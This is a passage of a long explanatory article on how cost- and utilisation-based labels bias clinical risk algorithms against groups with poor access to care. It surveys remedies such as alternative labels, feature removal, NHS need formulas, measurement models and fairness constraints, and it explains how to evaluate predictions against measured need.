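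Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have equally severe heart failure. In group A, 20 arrive at an emergency department and doctors admit half, which gives 10 admissions. In group B, where fewer people get regular treatment, 30 arrive and doctors admit 40%, which gives 12. Relative to group A's need, a model trained on emergency visits would overstate group B's by half, and one trained on admissions would overstate it by a fifth. If only 20 people from group B had arrived, doctors would have admitted 8, and the admission label would have understated the group's need.

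Among matched emergency visits in Boston, Chang and colleagues found that doctors admitted white patients in 37.7% of visits and Black patients in 35.0%. The pattern was similar at a Michigan hospital. Matching can't remove every difference in illness, but it makes a difference in doctors' decisions a plausible explanation for the remaining gap. Before matching, the Boston rates were 50.9% and 35.9%, so a model trained on raw admissions would learn a much wider gap, most of which reflects age, complaint and urgency.

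The upward effect appears at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where Black patients made about 16% more emergency visits per chronic condition than white patients and 45% fewer outpatient visits. The comparison is crude because visits don't rise in proportion to the number of conditions. Even so, labels based on emergency visits and outpatient visits would err in opposite directions for the same patients.

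Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, call hospitalisation rates a poor proxy because people who face barriers to care may appear to be at lower risk than they are. They give no figures for this effect and warn only that risk may be underestimated. That warning is too simple for conditions in which missed care soon leads to an emergency, because barriers to care can then increase admissions.

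Readmission labels introduce further selection, because only people who have already been admitted can be readmitted. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used readmission within 30 days as one of 14 outcomes for comparing models, and required at least two years of earlier records for each patient. That rule is sensible for a technical comparison, but it excludes people who had no contact with the hospital until they became seriously ill. Data from a single hospital can also record a patient as not readmitted when they were readmitted to a different one.

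### Severity grades and knee pain

The scale a doctor uses to grade a disease may miss some kinds of illness, even though it doesn't count visits or spending. The best evidence comes from knee osteoarthritis, where Black, poorer and less educated patients report more pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee.

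A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested the second explanation, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. They trained a neural network on X-rays, using the patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes the design. The participants were aged 45 to 79 and had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used 2,877 of them for training and kept 1,295 for the final test. They measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained after adjusting for each measure of severity.

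The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). The network's predictions accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much, and the results for income and education were similar. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard grade leaves out. This matters for treatment because doctors use the grade when considering a knee replacement. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could match them perfectly and still underrate the same patients.

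Reported pain reflects more than physical damage, and more than half of the racial difference in pain remained unexplained. A network might also recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients on that basis. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for finding such shortcuts, notes that researchers have recovered demographic attributes from the internal representations of radiology models. The knee network did worse when the team removed Black, poorer or less educated patients from the training data, even with the number of patients held constant. It may have learned to detect damage that is more common in those groups, but a shortcut could also explain the result. A shortcut is a much less plausible explanation if a model predicts pain well among Black patients alone.

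Triage grades in emergency departments may also be biased. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describe two studies of a widely used urgency scale in which staff gave less urgent grades to Black or other minority patients more often than to white patients. The studies could not rule out that the minority patients were less ill. Chang and colleagues, concerned about bias in triage, repeated their matching without triage grades and got similar results.

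### What the federal review found

Of the 58 studies in the agency's review, 17 examined how algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities, and the other 41 only tested ways of reducing bias. Eleven of the 17 found that algorithms, 13 between them, perpetuated or worsened disparities. Five found that four algorithms reduced them, and one found no effect. These numbers don't give the share of all medical algorithms that are harmful, because researchers tend to study the ones they suspect. Most of the studies also modelled what an algorithm would have done, instead of observing patients whose care depended on it. Tipton and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 12 studies and high in five.

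The clearest success was the Lung Allocation Score, which ranks patients for transplants using estimates of their survival with and without one. Before its introduction, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Other changes in care may have contributed, since the study compared two periods without a control group. But unlike most of the other studies, it measured what happened to patients. A revised system for allocating kidneys also narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in access to the waiting list, though the evidence was weaker. That system used ethnicity as an input specifically to reduce existing disparities.

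Not all the harmful cases were caused by labels that depend on access. Three studies tested scores that hospitals might use to ration intensive care in a crisis, and found that the scores overestimated Black patients' risk of dying compared with white patients'. Hospitals record deaths reliably, so missing outcomes probably don't explain this. Patients with the best chance of survival get priority in a crisis, so a patient whose score is too high can be denied a ventilator, whereas care management programmes leave out patients whose scores are too low.

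Another algorithm searched clinical notes for patients who were misusing opioids and might need help. It missed 32% of these patients who were Black and 17% of those who were white or Hispanic. A single miss rate for all patients would not have shown this difference.

### Models trained on whole health records

Developers train a newer kind of model on millions of patient histories to predict the events in them, often the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. They can then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. In the first stage, which is most of the training, every recorded event serves as a label, so an access barrier that affects diagnoses, tests and admissions affects many of the model's labels at once.

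Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict more than 1,000 diseases. Some participants' histories lacked hospital or general practice records, and the model learned to use these gaps in data collection. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

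Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are usually sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute some of it to incomplete data. The gaps they studied arose because some sources of records were missing, not because patients couldn't get care. Both kinds of gap look the same in a patient's history, so a model that treats one as a sign of health will probably treat the other the same way.

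The comparison by Jeanselme and colleagues appears more encouraging. They tested six models of this type on records from a New York medical centre with about 6.7 million patients and on a public set of intensive care records from Boston. For each outcome, they measured how much performance differed by sex, race and how often patients used care, and ranked the models from the smallest gaps to the largest. The six record-trained models had average ranks between 3.1 and 4.0, while the best conventional model came last on both datasets, at 6.1 and 6.3. The improvement was greatest for the gap between patients who used care often and those who used it rarely.

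Ranks don't show how large the gaps were, and race was missing for more than 60% of the New York patients. More importantly, the researchers judged every model against recorded outcomes and excluded patients with no data in the observation period. Like an audit against cost, this comparison can't detect undiagnosed disease, so it supports a claim about equal accuracy but not about need.

Frequent users of care can also dominate measures of accuracy. In *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn that repeated events inflate the performance of models that predict a patient's next visit. Once a record contains a diabetes diagnosis, it is easy to predict that the code will appear again, so a model can score well without identifying any new cases. People who rarely see a doctor have few repeated codes to predict. The researchers recommend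 separating first diagnoses from later ones, and tested their own model on new cases of dementia and knee osteoarthritis.

Even a first diagnosis is dated to when a clinician recognised the disease, which may be years after it began. To test whether these models share the cost label's fault, researchers would need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on recognition, such as the blood tests that revealed the undiagnosed diabetes. Delphi-2M used detailed information about past illness but predicted diabetes less accurately than a single HbA1c reading, which suggests how much a direct measurement can add.

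## Ways to correct a utilisation-based prediction

A health system that has only records of cost or service use can try to correct its predictions by changing the label, removing features, neutralising them, modelling how need turns into a record, constraining the results for each group, or adding race as a predictor. All of these methods rely on information or assumptions from outside the records, because very different patterns of need can produce the same records. They differ mainly in what they assume and in how easily anyone can check those assumptions.

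### Choosing a different label

The most direct remedy is to train the model to predict something closer to need. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, replacing total cost with a count of active chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. This remedy assumes that the health system has a better label for everyone in its training data, and that access barriers distort that label less than they distort cost. A count of diagnoses easily meets the first condition, but it only partly meets the second because it misses undiagnosed illness.

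Accuracy is a poor guide for a developer who has to choose between several candidate labels without a direct measure of need. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* that models for the hospital study's three labels had similar predictive power, although two of the labels were biased. Their alternative, AEquity, estimates how much data a model needs to learn the characteristics of the patients in each group.

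AEquity starts with a small sample containing equal numbers of patients from each group. For the patients whom a candidate label marks as high-risk, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error falls as the number of patients grows. AEquity fits a curve to this decline and uses the curve's second derivative to estimate the sample size each group requires, reported as a base-2 logarithm. A difference of 1 between two groups therefore means that one needs twice as many patients as the other. If the values are close, the label probably selects similar patients in both groups, so the developer should choose the label with the smallest difference.

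Gulamali and colleagues tested this method on 1,024 patients, 3% of their available data. Among patients at high risk by total cost, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which corresponds to a sample about 1.4 times as large. Among those at high risk by chronic conditions, there was no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore led to the same choice of label as the hospital study, chronic conditions, with far fewer patients. In the low-risk group, however, Black and white patients differed significantly under all three labels, though least under chronic conditions. This is a concern because patients with unmet need tend to have low scores.

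AEquity measures whether a label selects similar patients from each group, not whether it tracks need. If one group had more kidney disease and another more lung disease, even a perfect label would select different kinds of patients from each. AEquity could also fail to flag a label that missed everyone with depression in both groups. In a second experiment, Gulamali and colleagues used data on 400 people from a national health survey to compare deaths over different follow-up periods as labels. On AEquity's measure, Black and white participants differed by 1.00 for deaths within one year and 0.60 for deaths within five, which favoured the longer period. But officials record early deaths about as reliably as later ones, so the larger difference probably reflects who dies early rather than an error in the label.

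Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone still has to obtain a better label after it detects a bad one. It is best suited to a low-effort first comparison of labels that a health system already has.

### Leaving features out

If cost is the only label available, a developer can still choose the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state exactly when removing one will help. Let Y be need, Y′ the recorded cost, Z the feature in question and X all the other features. The longer model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z] and the shorter one predicts E[Y′ | X]. The shorter model is at least as good at predicting need, measured by average squared error, if

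Cov(longer model's prediction, Y | X) ≤ 0

In words, among patients who are alike in all other features, those whom the longer model scores higher must not be needier on average. When the longer model's prediction is linear in Z, the developer can check the signs of two correlations instead:

sign of Cov(Z, Y | X) = − sign of Cov(Z, Y′ | X)

A feature should be removed from the model if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with cost in one direction and with need in the other. Adding a feature spreads the predictions out, which reduces the error only if it moves them towards patients' true need, and this kind of feature moves them away from it.

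The following example uses invented figures for the two patients described earlier, who have the same recorded diagnoses, but one sees doctors often and the other rarely.

| | Frequent visitor | Rare visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Need | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Recorded cost | $7,200 | $6,000 |
| Score with past visits as a feature | $7,200 | $6,000 |
| Score without past visits | $6,600 | $6,600 |

Past visits are associated with higher cost but lower need, so the condition holds. Removing them from the model reduces the root mean squared error against need from about $4,280 to $3,940. It also stops the model from ranking the frequent visitor first. But the model now ties the two patients, because it has no information that would let it rank the needier one higher.

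Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital data by comparing two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 predictors, including age, sex, race, past spending and current health. The other used 128, all describing current health. They defined high need as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the 128-predictor model selected more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than the 150-predictor model.

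The result is encouraging because a health system could make this change without collecting new data. It is weaker evidence for the sign rule itself, because the researchers removed 22 predictors together and did not show that each one met the condition. Age, for instance, may well be related to cost and need in the same direction. The measure of need also favoured the shorter model, because a model based only on current illness is well suited to identifying people who will have several chronic diseases next year.

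The main difficulty is that a developer can calculate a feature's correlation with cost but not with need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring need in a smaller group of patients, too few to train a model but enough to compare sets of features. If that is impossible, a developer can simulate need under a range of assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests, using assumed rates of reoffending. The model with fewer features was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and the model with more features was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The researchers could not tell from the arrest records which assumption was true.

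### Holding access at its average

Removing a feature also lets correlated features act as proxies for it. In the earlier example of two diseases that require the same care, a cost model without group membership scored disease P at $7,000 and disease Q at $5,000, because most people with Q belonged to the group with poor access. If the developer includes group membership when fitting the model, it predicts $8,000 for either disease in group A and $4,000 in group B. Scoring everyone at the average of the two groups' predictions then gives both diseases $6,000. This is still less than the $10,000 of care each patient needs, but the two diseases are now correctly ranked as equal.

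The National Health Service (NHS) in England has used this technique to share out money for mental health care between areas. Anselmi, Everton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating local need for mental healthcare to inform fair resource allocation*, describe a formula that they fitted to the records of 43,751,535 adults. It has two steps:

cost = a + b × need variables + c × supply variables + error

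estimated need = a + b × need variables + c × average supply

The need variables included age, sex, household type, certain physical illnesses and the local rate of out-of-work benefits. The supply variables were the driving time to the nearest mental health provider's headquarters, the local health organisation, and how much each general practice's patients used each provider. Every extra ten minutes of driving lowered a person's expected cost by £3.30 a year, against an average of £80.60. The formula uses the average driving time for everyone, so it doesn't treat people in remote places as healthier just because they use less care.

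Ethnicity was harder to classify. Black Caribbean people cost £134 a year more than White British people with similar characteristics, which suggested higher need, but a negative coefficient could mean either lower need or unmet need. For negative coefficients, Anselmi and colleagues looked for a clinical explanation in the literature and asked experts at NHS England. Where they found none, they attributed the coefficient to unmet need and neutralised it in the same way as distance. They kept the variable in the first step so that other variables would not absorb its effect. Neutralising the coefficient stops the formula from counting low spending on a group as low need, but it does not add anything for care that the group has missed.

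The resulting estimates differed greatly from actual spending. Matching spending to them would have meant moving 14% of the mental health budget between local health organisations. The neediest area had an index 62% above the national average and the least needy 35% below it, and deprived areas generally had higher indices. The formula informed the distribution of about 12% of the money that NHS England allocated to local organisations from 2019/20 to 2023/24. The researchers had no separate measure of need, so they couldn't test whether the formula reflects need better than past spending did.

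The technique depends on sorting variables into need and supply, but some reflect both. Each extra percentage point of local residents on out-of-work benefits raised expected cost by £2.70. If poverty makes people ill and also keeps them from getting care, that figure is too low, and the formula will allocate too little to poor areas. Holding the benefit rate at its average would be worse, because it would remove the effect of poverty on illness as well as its effect on access. Anselmi and colleagues call for better measures of access to separate these effects. They also left out mental health diagnoses, although these improved predictions, because providers recorded them so unevenly that the formula would have underestimated need in areas with poor records.

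A developer could apply the same two steps to a care management score if they had data on distance, insurance and appointment availability. Claims data usually contain little of this beyond the type of insurance.

### How funding formulas add money for unmet need

Holding supply at its average can't reveal need that goes unmet everywhere, or for reasons the model leaves out, so some health systems add a separate adjustment for unmet need. Penno, Gauld and Audas (2013), in *How are population-based funding formulae for healthcare composed?*, compared the formulas that seven health systems used in 2012 and found such an adjustment in four.

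| Health system | Adjustment for unmet need in 2012 |
|---|---|
| England | 10% of the budget, according to how far disability-free life expectancy falls short of 70 years |
| Scotland | Extra weight for areas with more circulatory disease |
| New South Wales | Aboriginal and homeless people counted at 2.5 times the weight of others, plus extra money for the neediest area |
| New Zealand | A fixed share of the budget, according to the number of Māori, Pacific and deprived residents |
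| Netherlands, Ontario, Stockholm | None |

England and Scotland looked for signs of ill health in the population, whereas New South Wales and New Zealand named groups already known to have poor health. Unlike cost data, death records and surveys can include people who never see a doctor, but they did not show how much funding to add for unmet need. Penno and colleagues report that England tried extensively to set the size of its adjustment from data and failed, so the 10% was a policy choice. England's allocations from 2019/20 still had a separate component for unmet need, but NHS England revises its formulas continually, so the rules may have changed since.

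The formulas also differ in how they treat distance. England treated it as a barrier that distorts use of care, and held it at its average value. New South Wales counted remoteness as a sign of need in its own right, partly because people in remote areas have more hospital admissions. Critics there objected that this would reward inefficient ways of providing care. Both approaches can be reasonable, because poor access can lower some kinds of use and raise others.

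These adjustments are suited to dividing money between areas. Low life expectancy in a district is a good reason to give it more nurses, but it doesn't identify which residents need one. Adding the same number of points to every resident's risk score would move the healthy up the list along with the ill.

### Modelling how need becomes a record

Another approach is to estimate need as a hidden quantity, using a statistical model of how need turns into a record. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, by Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, applies it to diabetes. Their model gives each person a hidden severity, u, which depends on the person's features. A person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but has a diagnosis only if

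u − t − e ≥ 0

where t is a threshold that depends on health insurance and e is a small positive amount that varies between individuals, for instance because some people avoid doctors. Uninsured people have a higher t, so their illness must become more severe before anyone diagnoses it. The model assumes that nobody has a mistaken diagnosis.

Diagnosis records alone can't determine the threshold t, because few diagnoses among uninsured people could mean either little diabetes or a high threshold. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore set the thresholds using published estimates of how many insured and uninsured diabetics are undiagnosed. They tested the model on a national survey that had measured everyone's blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, especially for uninsured people when insurance status was a feature. The measurement model was well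 calibrated for both groups and outperformed ordinary models, whether or not they included insurance status.

In the earlier diabetes example, the predicted risk is 8.4% for insured people and 7.1% for uninsured people, and doctors find 84% and 71% of cases, respectively. Dividing each predicted risk by the share of cases found gives the true risk of 10% for both groups.

An error in the outside estimate makes the correction wrong too, and even a modest error can change which group appears to have the higher risk. If doctors found 80% of cases among uninsured people, that group's true risk would be 8.9%, lower than that of insured people. If they found only 60%, it would be 11.8%, which is higher. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying such assumptions to see how much the predictions change. Being able to do so is an advantage over ordinary regression on a proxy, which implicitly assumes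 that the records miss nobody, or miss everyone equally.

Their simulation of policing and arrests suggests different advice from the rule about leaving features out. A measurement model that included neighbourhood predicted behaviour better than the ordinary models with or without it, and almost as well as a model trained on the true outcome. Without neighbourhood, the measurement model's errors again varied with the level of policing, because a model needs information about who faces a barrier to correct for it. But the researchers had given the model nearly correct assumptions about the simulated population, and they doubt anyone could do so for real crime.

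This correction is easier for diabetes because a blood test can show who has it, and national surveys have already measured how many cases doctors miss. No comparable figure exists for the share of people who need a care manager but have low recorded costs. The correction also works mainly between groups. It raises the scores of uninsured people as a group but does little to distinguish a healthy uninsured person from one with an undiagnosed illness.

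### Imposing a fairness constraint on biased labels

A developer can also leave the label and features alone and require the model to satisfy a fairness criterion. Such a constraint tends to make predictions worse when the labels are sound and the groups differ in need, but it can counteract bias in the labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training on biased labels with a fairness constraint sometimes recovers the best possible model exactly.

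In one example of bias, the records mark a random share of the people in need in group B as not in need. Suppose group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000. In each group, 10% have worrying symptoms, 60% of those with symptoms are in need, and nobody else is. The most accurate rule selects everyone with symptoms. But if the records miss half of the people in need in group B, they will list 180 of the 300 people with symptoms in group A as in need, and only 30 of the 100 in group B. A model that minimises errors against these records will select everyone with symptoms in group A and nobody in group B.

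Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity in both groups. It rules out selecting people with symptoms only in group A, because sensitivity for recorded need would be 100% in group A and zero in group B. Selecting everyone with symptoms in both groups produces 190 errors against the records, and selecting nobody produces 210, so the model selects everyone with symptoms, which is the right answer. However, if both groups had 1,000 people, selecting nobody would produce 90 errors and selecting everyone with symptoms 110. The constraint would then take care away from group A without giving any to group B. Blum and Stangl's proof therefore requires group A to be large enough and the labels not too noisy.

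The equal opportunity constraint works here because the people in group B with recorded need are a random sample of everyone in need in that group, so sensitivity measured on them is right on average for the whole group. Access barriers rarely leave need unrecorded at random. In the population where the model passed every audit against cost, it could distinguish people in need who had low costs from those who had high costs. Sensitivity for high cost was already equal across groups, so imposing equal opportunity would not have changed the gap in sensitivity for need.

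Enforcing demographic parity can also correct the prediction, but under narrower conditions. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) imagines a fair world in which the groups have equal rates of the true outcome, and a biased process that produces the data. If the process only changes labels, the data still contain the same people with the same features. A model's selection rates don't depend on the labels in the test data, so the fair model, which has no parity gap in the fair world, has none in the biased data either. Training a model to reduce the gap therefore pushes it towards the fair model.

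Demographic parity overcorrects when people are missing from the data altogether. Suppose half of those in need in group B never reach a clinic and have no record. The data then contain 970 people from group B, of whom 70 have symptoms. A rule that selects everyone with symptoms would select 7.2% of group B in the data and 10% of group A. This satisfies equal opportunity, because the rule selects everyone in need who appears in the data, but it violates parity. A developer could restore parity by selecting another 27 people from group B who have no symptoms. Favier and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments on artificial data, where a method that trains a model to hide group membership from an adversary did best overall when the labels were biased but performed poorly when the sample was biased.

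Favier and colleagues also show that data can contradict the assumption of equal need. Suppose the records show need in 16% of group A and 8% of group B, and that group A's records are accurate. Equal need would mean that barriers hide half of the need in group B. If they hide the same share for every illness, no kind of patient in group B can have more than a 50% chance of recorded need. A developer who finds that group B's dialysis patients nearly always have recorded need can conclude that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The weakest is probably that barriers hide the same share for every illness, since they hide depression far more easily than kidney failure. Favier and colleagues call this assumption a simplification that the mathematics requires.

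Both papers assume that the groups truly have equal rates of the outcome. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate model of its type is already fair and its accuracy is robust. This condition is hard to meet, because even the best possible model can have unequal sensitivity when groups contain different mixes of patients. Assuming equal need would also have been wrong at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where parity would have taken places from the sicker group.

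### Race as a predictor

Whether a model should include race depends largely on whether the bias is in its features or its label. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied bias in a feature, family history, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. They predicted ten-year colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of colorectal cancer than white participants, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9%, against 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2%, against 4.4%).

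Among participants of the same age, a known family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants but did not increase them for Black participants (0.98). A model without race applied a single multiplier of 1.26 to everyone and underestimated the risk for Black participants. Zink and colleagues then added race to the model, both on its own and in combination with family history. With this change, having no recorded family history could lower predicted risk less for Black participants than for white participants. The new model was better calibrated for both groups, and the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

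The C-statistic rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, so the main gain was in comparing Black with white participants rather than in identifying who would get cancer. Race also had a large effect of its own. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this to differences in screening, access to care and environment, among other causes. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 66.1% to 74.4% came from correcting the family history data.

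Adding race to a cost model would make it predict cost more accurately but need less accurately. The model could learn that the hospital spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, and lower Black patients' scores to match. Zink and colleagues similarly warn that adjusting for race may not help if the label is biased. A developer could instead include race while fitting the cost model, then set it to its average for every patient when scoring them, as the NHS formula did with ethnicity. But that would erase any real difference in need that the other features miss. Mikhaeil and colleagues add that using a protected characteristic, even to correct a bias, may conflict with American law against treating people differently because of it.

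American health systems have been removing race from clinical tools, most of which do not predict cost. The leading example is an equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review, reports that the equation raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. If a transplant list required a result of 20 or lower, a Black patient at 18 would have been adjusted to about 21 and would not have qualified. The review concludes that the adjustment delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

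A version of the equation without race appeared in 2021, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from this equation and three other tools, and 721 patients then moved onto or up the kidney transplant list (AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*). Delco.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) lists the other tools as a lung function test, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. It also reports that 63 of the 721 patients received a kidney during 2023. These figures show that the change affected decisions about patients, but they don't show how many of the 63 would have received a kidney anyway or, since donor kidneys are scarce, who waited longer as a result.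 In New York City, seven health systems had dropped race from one of three priority tools by 2023, according to an evaluation by CERCA, the city's programme for removing race from clinical algorithms.

The objection to the kidney adjustment is that it made ill patients look healthier than they were. The same objection applies to including race in a cost model, but not to including it in the colorectal cancer model, where leaving it out made Black participants look healthier than they were. Removing race from every tool would lower the Black share of that model's higher-risk half from 74.4% to 66.1%, and would probably reduce the number of Black patients offered screening.

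## What a need-based evaluation requires

A health system that changes its label or drops a feature must compare the new scores with need to find out whether the change helped. It can't do this from its own records, because they contain little information about people with unmet need. An evaluator has to collect new data on need, including among people who were not selected on the basis of their scores.

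### Defining the need and the population

The evaluator should write down what counts as need before seeing any results, so that nobody can later pick the definition that makes the score look best. For a care management programme, people might count as in need if they have at least two uncontrolled long-term conditions that regular help from a nurse could improve. The assessment should take place close to the day of selection, before the programme has had time to change its patients' need.

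The definition also has to specify whose need counts. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, call these people the reference population and argue that it should at least match the population on which the model is used. They imagine a firm whose reputation deters women from applying. Its new staff may resemble its applicants, but only because the women it deterred are missing from both groups. Similarly, a hospital that people in group B avoid could look fair when evaluated only on its own patients.

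The most important performance measure depends on how the score is used. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, compares three hospital tools. For a readmission model used to allocate follow-up care, it prioritises the rate of missed cases, because a miss leaves a patient without help while a false alarm only wastes some staff time. For sepsis alerts, it also holds the number of alarms fixed, because nurses start to ignore a system that goes off too often. A score used in talks with families about end-of-life care has to be well calibrated, because people act on the number itself. Care management is closest to the readmission case, except that the number of places is usually fixed.

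### Measures that don't depend on past care

No single measure of need is free of problems, but several are available for people who have never seen a doctor.

| Measure | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey | Can reach people with no medical records | Some people don't answer, and some questions depend on past care |
| Scheduled examination | Gives everyone the same measurements | People who find it hard to reach a clinic may not attend |
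| Test given to a random sample | Finds illness that nobody has noticed | Covers only conditions that have a test |
| Patient-reported symptoms | Captures pain and distress | People with the same illness may describe it differently |
| Linked death records | Nearly complete, even for people who avoided doctors | Deaths come late and reflect much besides health care |

A survey provides an independent measure of need only if its answers don't depend on access to care. If it asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, the 29% of uninsured diabetics who have no diagnosis will answer no, and the survey will miss them as the records did. Asking how far people can walk before they are out of breath avoids this problem, although someone who has been breathless for years may think it normal.

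Examinations and tests don't depend on what people have noticed or been told. But a blood test that detects diabetes doesn't show whether a care manager would help, so the evaluator will often have to combine it with questions about symptoms and daily life. Death records are best used to check whole groups. They can show that people in a district have been dying early, but not which living residents need a nurse, and they provide little information about arthritis or depression.

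### Need in the Canadian provinces

The choice of measure can change which group appears to be in greater need. Kephart and Asada (2009), in *Need-based resource allocation*, estimated how much care people in each Canadian province needed, using a sample of 111,249 adults from a 2000–2001 national survey. One version used only age and sex. The other added self-reported health, chronic conditions and risks such as smoking, and held income, education and region at their averages, much as the English mental health formula did with distance. For both versions, they calculated the average amount of care used across Canada by people with given characteristics, then applied those averages to each province's population.

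The table shows the lowest and highest provincial estimates, relative to the Canadian average.

| Service | Age and sex only | With health measures |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | −2.1% (Alberta) to +1.9% (Saskatchewan) | −5.6% (Quebec) to +11.8% (Nova Scotia) |
| Specialists | −1.4% (Alberta) to +0.4% (Nova Scotia) | −14.2% (Quebec) to +8.7% (British Columbia) |
| Hospitals | −6.1% (Alberta) to +8.6% (Saskatchewan) | −7.2% (Newfoundland) to +20.9% (Nova Scotia) |

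Kephart and Asada then compared these estimates with deaths before age 75. Nova Scotia had above-average need on every measure. Newfoundland's estimated need was below average for all three services in both versions, but it had the country's highest premature mortality and lowest life expectancy. Quebec showed a similar mismatch.

One possible explanation is that surveys count people living with a diagnosis. Suppose 100 people a year develop heart disease in each of two provinces. If they live for ten years after diagnosis in the first province and five in the second, a survey will find about 1,000 patients in the first and 500 in the second. The second province will appear healthier, even though diagnosis comes later and survival is worse there. People who die of a first heart attack before being diagnosed never appear in the survey.

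Kephart and Asada did not test this explanation, and they add that people who die suddenly place little demand on health services. That is a fair point about next year's hospital budget, but a poor reason to discount such people in a programme meant to prevent crises. Their study can't show which measure was right, because both versions estimated need from average use of care, and mortality doesn't measure need for any particular service. The study is still a good argument for using two measures with different weaknesses. If both show more need in the same group, as in Nova Scotia, the conclusion is fairly safe, and if they disagree, the evaluator should report both.

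### Assessing people the score did not select

An evaluator who assesses only selected patients will never find anyone the score missed. In the population where the cost score passed every audit, the programme selected 75 people from each group, all of them in need. Of the 925 people left unselected in each group, 25 were in need in group A and 125 in group B. Suppose the evaluator assesses 300 randomly chosen unselected people in each group, without error.

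| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected people | 925 | 925 |
| Assessed at random | 300 | 300 |
| Found to be in need (expected) | 8 | 41 |
| Estimated number in need whom the score missed | 25 | 126 |
| Estimated sensitivity for need | 75% | 37% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 61% to 86% | 31% to 44% |

The estimated number missed is the number of unselected people multiplied by the share of the sample in need. Sensitivity is then 75 divided by the sum of 75 and that estimate. The two confidence intervals are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap does not appear in the cost records, where sensitivity for high cost was 93.8% in both groups.

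Real assessments make mistakes, which matter more when need is rare. Suppose the assessment wrongly finds 3% of healthy people to be in need. These errors would raise the number counted as in need by about nine in group A, to 17, and by about eight in group B, to 49. The estimated sensitivities would fall to 59% and 33%. The gap would still be visible, but group A would look much worse served than it is. A second, more careful assessment of everyone who appears to be in need would remove most of these errors.

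To include people missing from the records, an evaluation has to sample from a different list. An insurer can draw its sample from all its members, including those with no claims, and a public health service might use a census or a register of addresses. If another 100 people in group B were on none of the health system's lists, and 30 of them were in need, sensitivity in group B would be 75 out of 230, or 33%, instead of 37.5%. Even good surveys miss some people. The Canadian survey had a response rate of 84.7%, but it excluded people on Indian reserves, in institutions, on military bases and in some remote areas. They made up only about 2% of the population aged 12 or over, but many of them probably had high need.

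An evaluator who knows who is in need in a random sample of the whole population can use the same sample to test any other way of choosing patients. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what an organisation would do without the model, such as ranking people by fixed categories. They credit the term to Johnson and Zhang. A score that misses many people in need in group B may still find more of them than doctors' referrals would, in which case replacing the score with referrals would miss even more.

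### What to report

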